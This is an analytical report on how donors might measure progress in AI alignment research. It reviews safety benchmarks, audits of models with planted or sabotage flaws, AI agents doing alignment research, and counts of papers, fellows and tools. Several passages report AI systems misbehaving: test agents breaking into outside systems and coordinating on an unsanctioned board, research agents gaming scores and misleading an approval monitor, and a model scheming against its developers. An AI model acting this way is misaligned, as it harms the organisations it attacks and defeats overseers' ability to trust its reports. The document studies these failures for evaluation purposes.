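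People can catch these failures today because they can check the answers. They may not be able to check the work of a much more capable system. If a model wrote a million lines of code a day, nobody would read it all, and a model that had only learned to look trustworthy would be hard to distinguish from a trustworthy one.

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, used a program to sort the field's articles by similarity into five groups: systems that act in an environment, systems that turn an input into an output, human values, governance, and the field's conceptual foundations. They acknowledged that the number of groups was partly their own choice. Some researchers call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has not yet converged on one main approach. Kirchner and colleagues thought this might be a strength, because exploration keeps a field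 from becoming rigid. But without a standard approach, it is harder for funders to judge new results.

### Three views of progress

On one view, progress means fewer failures in existing models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) work from this view in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They point out that many failures, such as deception and sycophancy, can already be measured with public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Researchers can therefore try one fix after another and measure each. These failures also affect people now, so a fix has some value even if it never helps with a more capable system.

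Others think a fix counts for little unless it would also work on far more capable systems, and showing that usually requires understanding why it works. If a model tells fewer lies in tests after extra training, it may have become more honest or it may have learned to recognise tests. The benchmark score would be the same. In 2026 Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues argued that handing alignment research to AI could be dangerous where human judgement is too poor to catch the AI's mistakes, a danger Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Some experiments are also designed with more capable systems in mind. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained their test models not to confess to their flaws, so that the results would apply to future models that could hide misconduct competently.

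A third group worries that some alignment work mainly speeds up capabilities. People prefer clever assistants, so training a model to satisfy people may also make it cleverer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) discuss this argument and several others for and against alignment research. They called all of them dubious because they thought the question needed data, but their data left them suspicious of much of the field. Most of them work at the Center for AI Safety, so their suspicion doesn't come from thinking the risks are imaginary.

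If this worry is right, even whether a result helps or does harm is in dispute. Suppose a new training method halves the chance that a model does something harmful in a given task, and the improvement persuades companies to use the model for four times as many tasks. The number of harmful acts would double. A defender of the method could reply that companies would have expanded their use anyway, and the dispute would then be about what would have happened without the method.

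The three views can lead donors to value the same grant very differently. A $10 million project that cuts sycophancy by half might look like a success under the first view, nearly irrelevant under the second and harmful under the third.

### Whether anyone can measure progress yet

One could argue from some of this disagreement that progress in alignment is not yet measurable. A measure needs an agreed outcome. The outcome that matters most is the behavior of systems more capable than today's, which nobody has observed. Researchers must therefore use proxies, but a proxy is informative only if the theory connecting it to the outcome is right. Since researchers disagree about the theory, no measure can show whether the field is making progress.

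Donors can use the same measurements without agreeing on which outcome matters. If one cares about sycophancy in today's chatbots and another about deception in future systems, they can still agree on how often a model flattered its users, and each can read the row of the results table that matters to them. But no single score will satisfy both, because adding up the rows requires agreeing on how much each one matters.

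The claim that nobody has observed the important outcome has weakened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

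These agents were far more capable than any system that existed when alignment researchers first wrote about reward hacking. An attack aimed at understanding the scorer fits what those researchers feared. A donor could now compare old predictions with events, for example by checking whether the safety scores developers recorded before July contained any sign of a break-in.

The incidents are still only a partial answer. They all happened during hacking tests, so they are weaker evidence of how the same models would behave in ordinary office work. Their number also depends on how much access developers give their agents, so it could rise even as the models improved. Above all, people noticed these break-ins and could read the agents' messages. The second group worries most about a system whose misconduct nobody notices, and a record of known incidents can't include that case.

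Some results mean the same thing under rival theories, even though a proxy depends on a theory. If auditors can't find a flaw that a colleague planted, they have little reason to trust their search for flaws that nobody planted, whatever one thinks the main danger is. Researchers can also test a proxy over time by recording which training methods do best on the models of 2026 and checking whether the same methods do best on those of 2028. The proxy would be poor if the order kept changing. A stable order would show that the proxy had held up through at least one increase in capability, though it might fail at a later one.

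The argument therefore rules out a single score that everybody should accept. It doesn't rule out tests that support narrower claims.

### Safety benchmarks

Benchmarks are the cheapest test and the easiest to misread. Ren and colleagues studied how far scores on safety benchmarks simply reflect a model's capability. They applied principal component analysis to 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation in scores, and they used each model's total on it as its capability score.

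They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 100 per cent if the order is identical and −100 per cent if it is reversed. The table gives some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
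|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinion back | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

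The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so the top four benchmarks are at least as closely correlated with general capability as those tests are with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. A company could raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

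The figure of "around half" depends on which benchmarks one counts. QuALITY is a reading test that researchers have used in experiments on supervising AI, and few people would call a high score on it evidence of safety. A correlation across models also doesn't show that a method is worthless. If a new training method raises one model's TruthfulQA score by ten points and leaves its capability score unchanged, the gain didn't come from capability, even though larger models also score higher. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can hold the model constant, but they think researchers tend to stop doing so once a benchmark becomes popular.

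The negative correlations may be more useful to a donor. Sycophancy was worse in more capable models, so waiting for better models would not have fixed it. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to work on problems like this, which grow or persist as models improve, rather than those that larger models will solve.

Later work suggests that the link with capability depends on small choices in scoring. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each as safe or unsafe. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge when the scoring gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when it counted only the safe ones. That second correlation had been 0.85 when they had tested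 only nine models.

R-Judge's official score has another fault, in that a program can outscore some models by calling every record unsafe. The score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. About 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would catch all of them, be right 52.7 per cent of the time, and get an F1 score of (2 × 0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

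The benchmarks also disagree about which models are safe. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three of them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, but came last at recognising safe records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish refusing a harmful task from trying and failing, so a weak model may look safe partly because it is incompetent. They ran each model only once per benchmark and call all their analyses exploratory, but the disagreement in the rankings is large enough to see without statistics.

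There is also evidence that safety is not just a by-product of capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of failures in AI agents, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater capability alone would predict. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks, several of which offer preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Agents in several of these benchmarks also recognised that an action was unsafe and did it anyway, and adding safety instructions to the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5 to 10 per cent.

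A benchmark score is also only an indirect measure of harm in the world. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied on pass or fail rates. They suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 15.2 per cent of those for sexual content. In a large sample of real conversations, 0.05 per cent of requests were about self-harm and 5.93 per cent were for sexual content. Multiplying the rates gives about one self-harm failure per 90,000 requests overall and one sexual-content failure per 110, so a sevenfold gap on the benchmark becomes an 800-fold gap in use. (These results are recalculated because the paper's own figures for two of its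 four categories, including sexual content, don't follow from its formula.) Neither gap accounts for how bad each failure is, and a single answer about self-harm could matter far more than a hundred involving sexual content.

People who define progress as fewer failures accept benchmarks if somebody has checked the scoring. Those who want lasting understanding have a strong objection, because 170 of the 210 benchmarks in the same review test only for risks that researchers have already identified, and just two test for unforeseen risks. Those who worry about capabilities would accept a benchmark only if larger models don't automatically do better on it. Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to come with its correlation with capability, which would take very little extra work once the models have been run.

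### Finding planted flaws

A researcher can avoid part of the problem of unknown outcomes by training a model to have a secret flaw and asking other people to find it. Because she knows what the flaw is, she can measure how often the auditors succeed. Anthropic ran a game of this kind in 2025, with a model that had a hidden tendency to exploit its reward. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of the four teams found it.

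Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to do the auditing. One agent held hundreds of conversations with each model in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, according to Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Ten behaviours are too few to show which auditing tools work best or on which kinds of model.

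Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test using 14 flaws, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each flaw into models in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, one of which worked better. These combinations produced 56 models.

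An AI investigator questioned each model, using one extra tool at a time, and then made ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator made 16 attempts at each model with each tool.

| What the investigator could use | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, a general auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |
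| Many opening phrases for the model to continue as plain text, written by a second AI | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |

The last row describes an especially well-hidden flaw, which ordinary conversation rarely revealed. The model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and behaved normally with everyone else. When it had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this clue and found the flaw in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model.

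Some tools made the investigator worse. Models adjusted towards honesty often admitted to misconduct they hadn't committed, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. In other cases a tool found the right evidence but the investigator misread it. A laboratory that checked only whether a tool's output contained a clue would have overestimated how much the tool helps.

The average success rate was 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned its flaw from example conversations and been better trained not to confess it. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An institute that had built the best tool in the table could therefore claim a gain of more than 20 points overall but almost none on the hardest type, and nobody knows which type future models will resemble.

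In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the auditing process that Anthropic uses before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he got all five right. Tossing a coin for each model would do this about one time in 32.

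The automated part of the audit would have caught only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It usually flagged the incriminating conversations, but their scores barely changed the averages. Suppose 20 of 2,000 conversations score 10 for misconduct and the rest average 3. The overall average would rise only to 3.07, which looks like noise. The researcher succeeded because he read the highest-scoring conversations himself.

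The sabotaging models in this experiment had no training in concealment, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues therefore claim only that the audit would catch a current Claude model that sabotaged the company openly. The harmless models were more erratic than the ones Anthropic releases, which made the game harder than a real audit in that respect.

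People who measure progress by counting failures can accept planted flaws as a good test of auditing, because the right answers are known. Those who want results that last may accept the test only when auditors fail, since, as Sheshadri and colleagues concede, a flaw planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerges gradually and affects the whole model. Those who worry about capabilities should object least, because finding a flaw doesn't make a model more capable. They might still complain that a passed audit gives a company a reason to release a model sooner.

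### AI agents as alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues went furthest in treating progress as a reduction in failures, by having AI agents do the research. Their August 2026 study mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as the researcher and covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, privacy violations and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model, and the agents shared their results and tried again.

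The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the method has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the study used a geometric mean to combine the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the three shares. Shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.27 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent couldn't win by improving on some benchmarks and ignoring another.

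The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. The top method in each ranking also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues tested one method for each failure on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. They also used Petri to provoke bad behaviour in long conversations, and the new methods did better in almost every comparison. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

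These checks are good evidence that the agents did more than learn the tests. But the original models had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so even a model 4.7 times as large was small. In a separate experiment, agents reduced all ten failures at once in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. None of the experiments tested whether the gains survive the long further training that companies use to make models better at other tasks.

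The study also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had spent an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and had each published on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

This isn't a fair contest, as Chen and colleagues say. Each researcher had one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest score from many attempts also makes the top method look better than it is. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scores had random errors of about 3 points, the top method would appear about 8 points better than it was. If the agents worked at a steady pace, they had tried at least 20 methods by the time they beat the best human idea,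 while the researchers had about four ideas per failure. A fairer test would give the researchers the same number of attempts, or compare their ideas with each agent's first one.

The total costs are closer than the hourly rates. The researchers earned $150 an hour, and an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. But five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the computers that trained the models, while one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. The agents' advantage is that they can try 150 ideas for what it costs a researcher to try one.

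Thirty further runs in which the agents started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which they chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That may be true of this task, but people had already done the parts that need the most judgement, by choosing the failures and building the benchmarks.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise this score, whereas Anthropic's training presumably had broader aims, so the gap in overall alignment could be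 much larger than seven points.

The agents also cheated. A monitoring program flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, an agent copied a benchmark's format into its training data or tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of these methods became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cases.

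The study is close to ideal for people who define progress as fewer measured failures, because it has clear targets and a fresh test at the end. People who want lasting understanding can point to the limits it lists. An agent can't improve a score for a failure nobody has thought to measure, and some dangerous failures may appear only after days of work, when each test would be slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities.

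That expectation should also trouble anyone who worries about speeding up AI, because much the same agents could work towards a capability benchmark instead. The study's check on general ability rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but it didn't reject methods that made the model better at them. Publishing the size of any such gains beside the safety scores would show how much of the safety improvement came with extra capability.

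## Papers, careers, tools and expert judgement as measures of alignment research

Donors judging an alignment institute are more likely to look at its papers, the careers of people who trained there, the use of its tools and the opinions of experts than to train models with hidden flaws as a test. Researchers have collected a fair amount of data on all four measures, but little of it was meant for judging a single institute.

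### How many safety papers there are

A study published in July 2026 used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. The model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The AI safety class covered the dangers of advanced systems, including systems that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. It contained 2,328 papers, and its share of the total grew about 25-fold.

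| Year | Safety papers | Safety share | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

A model that reads only abstracts will make mistakes, but a steady error rate can't explain the growth. It labelled 9 papers in 2019, so it can't have wrongly labelled more than one in 300 of the papers it read that year. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 papers it labelled in 2026 would be mistakes. But the rate could have risen if researchers now put words like "alignment" in the abstracts of ordinary papers because the topic is fashionable. An institute that wanted a higher count could do the same.

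The count leaves out blog posts, workshop papers and preprints that never reached one of the three conferences, and much safety research appears only in those forms. It includes just five papers on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, and nine on control, which aims to keep an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to. The tests with planted flaws are one of the better ways of measuring alignment research, but they rely on model organisms, so the count hardly covers them.

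The count also doesn't show how much each paper matters for extreme risks. Its creators wanted to add a score for this, but found that language models judged it badly and human judges sometimes contradicted each other. A paper on a narrow kind of jailbreak therefore counts as much as one that changes how companies train their models.

### Who writes the papers

The same study searched the full text of the safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model checked whether each one had employed an author or paid for the work, or whether the paper only mentioned it. In 2019, five of the nine papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available had one, or 16 per cent. The search probably missed about a tenth of the links, but adding those would raise the figure only to 17 or 18 per cent.

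Roughly five in six conference papers on safety come from people with no visible tie to the organisations set up to do safety research. A new institute that published 30 conference papers a year would add about 3 per cent to the 2026 total, and some of those papers would have appeared anyway. A separate institute is probably a poor way for a donor to get more papers on popular topics, such as interpretability (657 papers since 2019) or training methods for alignment (457).

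The case for a separate institute is stronger for work that conferences rarely publish and university careers rarely reward. Janelia makes the same argument for building microscopes. The low count for control might mean that the topic is neglected, or only that people who work on it publish elsewhere, and a donor would have to ask those people to find out.

The 16 per cent also does not measure the safety organisations' influence. A university student who wrote a paper after reading a safety institute's blog post would count as an outsider, so the organisations' share of papers could fall because their ideas had spread.

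### Counts that depend on the definition

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a much broader definition. It counts research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects, including work on biased credit scoring, explanations of a model's decisions and robustness to noisy data. Staff labelled articles by hand, and ETO then built a classifier to imitate their judgements.

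ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles by this definition between 2018 and 2023. The conference study found 215 between 2019 and 2023. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because ETO searched a far larger body of literature, but a donor's idea of how crowded the field is would depend heavily on which one they heard.

ETO's rules also exclude research agendas, and make an article less likely to count if its main contribution is to reframe a problem. Much early alignment research did this. An institute that spent five years working out what it would mean for a system to be safe could therefore publish a great deal and barely appear in ETO's figures, while a group that tested image classifiers on blurry photographs would be well represented.

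Even with a fixed definition, figures can change between editions of the same report. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022, found that 40 per cent of safety articles had American authors and that the average safety article had 33 citations. The next year's edition, which covered 2018 to 2023, gave figures of 30 per cent and 28 citations. Five of the six years overlap, so changes in the underlying data probably explain part of the difference. The average for all AI articles was 16 citations in both editions, but neither comparison with safety articles corrects for the year or type of article.

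In 2020, two volunteers released a bibliographic database of research on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. It listed about 360 papers and reports from safety organisations since 2016. The volunteers included a paper only if it was motivated by the problem of making such AI safe, and left it out if somebody would probably have written it anyway.

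That rule is the deletion test applied to a researcher's motives. It follows from the view that only work aimed at far more capable systems counts, and it was practical because the volunteers lacked the expertise to judge quality. But a machine-learning researcher objected that it favoured people at organisations known for caring about safety. The list included one paper on making image classifiers robust, which had co-authors at DeepMind, but omitted another by the same first author from the same year with four times as many citations. He added that two early papers on proving that a neural network will behave as specified had started a line of research, and that the same work would surely have qualified if a safety organisation had done it, even if nobody had built on it.

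The volunteers added the papers he named but expected to remove them later, along with many of DeepMind's. They agreed that a better database would account for how notable each paper was, but said they had no way to judge notability.

Which formats were counted mattered as much as which topics. Technical papers from safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. When the volunteers added blog posts, the number of items rose from 125 to 161. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a prominent group, had stopped publishing most of its research by default, so its count for 2020 was close to zero regardless of what it had discovered.

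### Staff numbers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on policy and other non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. These figures measure input, so if a donor doubled an institute's staff, its headcount would double even if the staff discovered nothing.

The estimates are also rough, because they cover organisations that call themselves safety organisations. A researcher at one university centre said it had about 18 people on technical safety, not the 10 listed. Someone at another centre thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the relevant topics. The estimates also leave out university researchers who study safety without using the label.

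Staff numbers still help interpret the paper counts. Between 2022 and 2025, safety organisations doubled their technical staff, while safety papers at the three conferences rose more than 15-fold, from 48 to 744. Staff at these organisations can't have written most of the extra papers, which fits the finding that outsiders did.

### Where MATS fellows go

MATS is a fellowship of about three months that pairs people who want to do alignment research with experienced mentors, in Berkeley, London or remotely. It is more like a campus than a grant programme is, because it offers housing, offices and a community as well as money. It has also published more about its alumni than Janelia has.

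In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 49 per cent were working on alignment or the control of AI systems, and another 29 per cent were doing independent alignment research. One person, or 1.4 per cent, was working on AI capabilities. About 68 per cent had published alignment research, most often as posts on the discussion site LessWrong, which a count of conference papers would miss.

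The combined figure of 78 per cent covers only people who answered the survey. If the 72 respondents were 46 per cent of alumni, there were about 157 alumni, of whom 56 were known to be doing alignment research. The true share could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents were doing such research, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. People who have left a field are probably less likely to answer its surveys.

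Later figures are similar. By early 2026 MATS had trained 446 fellows, who had co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations. MATS said that about 80 per cent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, a figure that covers only those who finished before 2025, according to a separate MATS call for applicants. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Clay looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, and also found that roughly 80 per cent worked in AI safety. But Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety, found only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and called the result "directional".

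A fifth of the alumni Clay studied had done more than one fellowship, so if each programme reports its own success rate, some people count as successes two or three times. He also estimated that about 30 of the 647 worked at the leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Someone who thinks alignment research mainly speeds up AI would want to know what those 30 do, and might also worry about the people on the safety teams.

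Smaller groups give much less stable figures. According to MATS, five months after the extension phase of one of its programmes, 61 per cent of participants were working full time on AI safety and 17 per cent had not found work. These percentages fit a group of 18 people, which would mean that three were out of work. If two of those three had found jobs, the share without work would have been 6 per cent.

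### How many would have entered the field anyway

The 80 per cent figure is less impressive because many MATS fellows were already trying to enter alignment research. In MATS's report on its winter 2023–24 programme, 24 per cent of the 63 fellows said they might otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21 per cent said they might have worked at a technology company on something else. Fellows could choose more than one answer.

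*Do AI safety talent programmes work* argues that a placement rate can't distinguish a programme that finds new people from one that gets committed people into jobs sooner. Both are worth funding, but they need different evidence. It also cites an estimate that 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. If that is about right, the field may no longer be short of junior researchers, and placing one more in a job may only displace another.

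In a 2025 alumni survey, 32 people said the programme had improved their skills, 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but if the number of jobs is fixed, a stronger CV mostly changes who gets them. According to an unsigned analysis found among MATS documents, the survey attracted successful alumni, so its results are an upper bound.

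Estimates of a training programme's contribution depend heavily on how many trainees would have entered the field without it. Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 trainees enter the field and each stays for ten years. The programme could claim 800 researcher-years. If 5 of the 80 would never have entered without it, and the other 75 each started six months sooner, it added 50 + 37.5, or about 88 researcher-years. If 20 would never have entered, and the other 60 each started six months sooner, it added 200 + 30, or 230. Nobody seems to have published how many MATS participants would never have entered the field without the programme.

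BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, has tried to measure its effect on careers. BlueDot's *2022 AI alignment course impact* estimates that 123 people, or 37 per cent of those who took its 2022 course, were working roughly full time on AI safety, compared with 18 when the course began. BlueDot compared what people had planned in 2022 with what they said in 2024, and concluded that 20 of the 123, or about 6 per cent of everyone who took the course, would not be in the field without it.

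The plans were useful because people wrote them down before they knew how things would turn out. But BlueDot was judging its own course, and some people with vague plans in 2022 would have joined a fast-growing field anyway.

Ryan Kidd, a director of MATS, thinks the right comparison is with junior researchers who apply for funding, move to a city where the field is concentrated and hope that a mentor answers their emails. He points out that MATS turns away many capable people, some with safety experience, who can't find anything better. He would also prefer an independent analysis to an internal one.

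Comparing fellows with rejected applicants could provide that analysis, as the NIH's index cards did for its trainee doctors. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, roughly 600 reached the last stage, 120 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list, according to an unsigned analysis of selection at MATS (2026). Comparing people just above and below the cut for the last stage would not work, because those who barely reached it almost never got a place. The people on the waiting list are a better comparison group, because mentors wanted them and chance probably had a lot to do with who was on the list. In earlier groups, the applications explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in how mentors later rated the fellows they had taken.

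With 120 people in one group and 63 in the other, a gap of 20 percentage points in the share still in the field three years later would be fairly clear, but a gap of 10 points might easily be due to chance. Some people on the waiting list will reapply and get in, which would shrink the gap. MATS would lose nothing by asking them all now for permission to follow their careers.

### Tools that alignment researchers share

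TransformerLens is a free Python library that Neel Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, started in 2022. A researcher uses it to load an openly available language model and run a sentence through it. The library records the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and the researcher can change some of them to see how the answer changes. This is the basic experiment of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a model.

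Downloads would be a bad measure of TransformerLens for the same reasons as for any Python package. Most interpretability papers come with public code, so an evaluator could get a better measure by taking a random hundred of the 657 interpretability papers in the conference study and counting how many load the library. The evaluator would then have to ask what its users would have done without it. General machine-learning software also lets researchers record and change a model's internal numbers, with more work, and there are rival libraries. TransformerLens probably saved many people some weeks and brought in some students who would otherwise have given up, but few of the results depended on it.

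The UK government's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a framework for testing models, in 2024. A test written in Inspect consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to a model, and a rule for scoring the answers. Anybody can then run the same test on models from different companies. METR had built its own platform for this and later moved to Inspect. That move is better evidence of Inspect's usefulness than thousands of downloads, because METR gave up a working platform that its staff already knew.

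Having many users makes Inspect more useful. Each group that writes its tests in the same format adds to the tests that every other group can run, and results are easier to check when others can repeat them. The same is true of TransformerLens to a smaller extent.

User counts are a weaker measure of a tool's value for AI safety than for biology, because a handful of companies train the most capable models. A Janelia sensor used by 1,000 laboratories has probably contributed to discoveries in all of them. But an interpretability tool could have 1,000 university users, all studying small open models, without affecting any system that a company releases. A method used only by the company with the most advanced model might matter more.

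The companies' use of outside methods is also hard to see. Their engineers may rebuild a method in their own code, since tools made for small public models often don't suit very large private ones. The engineers then wouldn't appear in download logs or cite anyone. An institute whose ideas had shaped the training of a widely used model might be unable to prove it.

### Use by AI developers

Companies publish some evidence, mainly in the documents, usually called system cards, that they release with new models. This evidence ranges from a passing mention to a changed decision, and an evaluator should distinguish between these.

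OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model gave scores on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak-resistance test that university researchers had developed. This shows that OpenAI ran the test and thought the result worth publishing, but not that a bad score would have delayed the release.

In 2025, Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, evaluated an early version of Claude Opus 4. It found that the model schemed against its developers' wishes so readily that it advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic published the advice in the system card and said that it had largely fixed the problem in the final model. Anthropic might have found the fault without Apollo, so the episode does not prove that Apollo's work changed the outcome. But it concerned one of the most capable models of its time, and outsiders can read what both organisations said.

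Hardly any of this would appear in a count of papers or users. It also has many contributors. In an interview for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, said the organisation definitely wouldn't exist without MATS. He also credited a personal grant, his mentor, people who encouraged him to try, and the donors who provided its starting capital. Each of them could truthfully report that Apollo would not exist without their help, and a donor who added up those reports would count Apollo five times.

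Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, is the most widely adopted alignment method. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop it in 2017, and companies came to use it routinely. In one search of preprints, the number of papers on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

A donor who had paid for RLHF could claim the field's greatest success. Models trained this way are far less likely to abuse their users or help with crimes, which pleases people who want fewer failures now. Researchers who want lasting methods object that RLHF depends on people being able to judge the answers. People who worry about capabilities point out that it helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions use, which drew money into building stronger models. Its defenders reply that companies would have found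 another way to make their models useful, and that researchers can't study harder alignment problems in models that don't follow instructions. Adoption proves that a method had influence, but people who agree on all the facts about RLHF can still disagree about whether its influence was good.

Companies will also more readily adopt a cheap test that their models pass than an expensive one that their models fail. An institute that reported its success as the number of companies using its tests would therefore be under some pressure to write easy ones.

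### What experts' ratings contain

Asking experts is the obvious alternative. It worked reasonably well for the NIH's Pioneer Awards, where expert ratings of papers clearly separated the groups being compared. Biologists broadly agree on what makes a paper important.

Ratings can contain less information than they appear to. MATS mentors score their fellows on several qualities, and in the selection analysis a single factor explained 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in these scores, so a mentor who thought well of a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. A donor who asked reviewers to score an institute separately for rigour, originality and importance might get three scores that reflect one overall impression.

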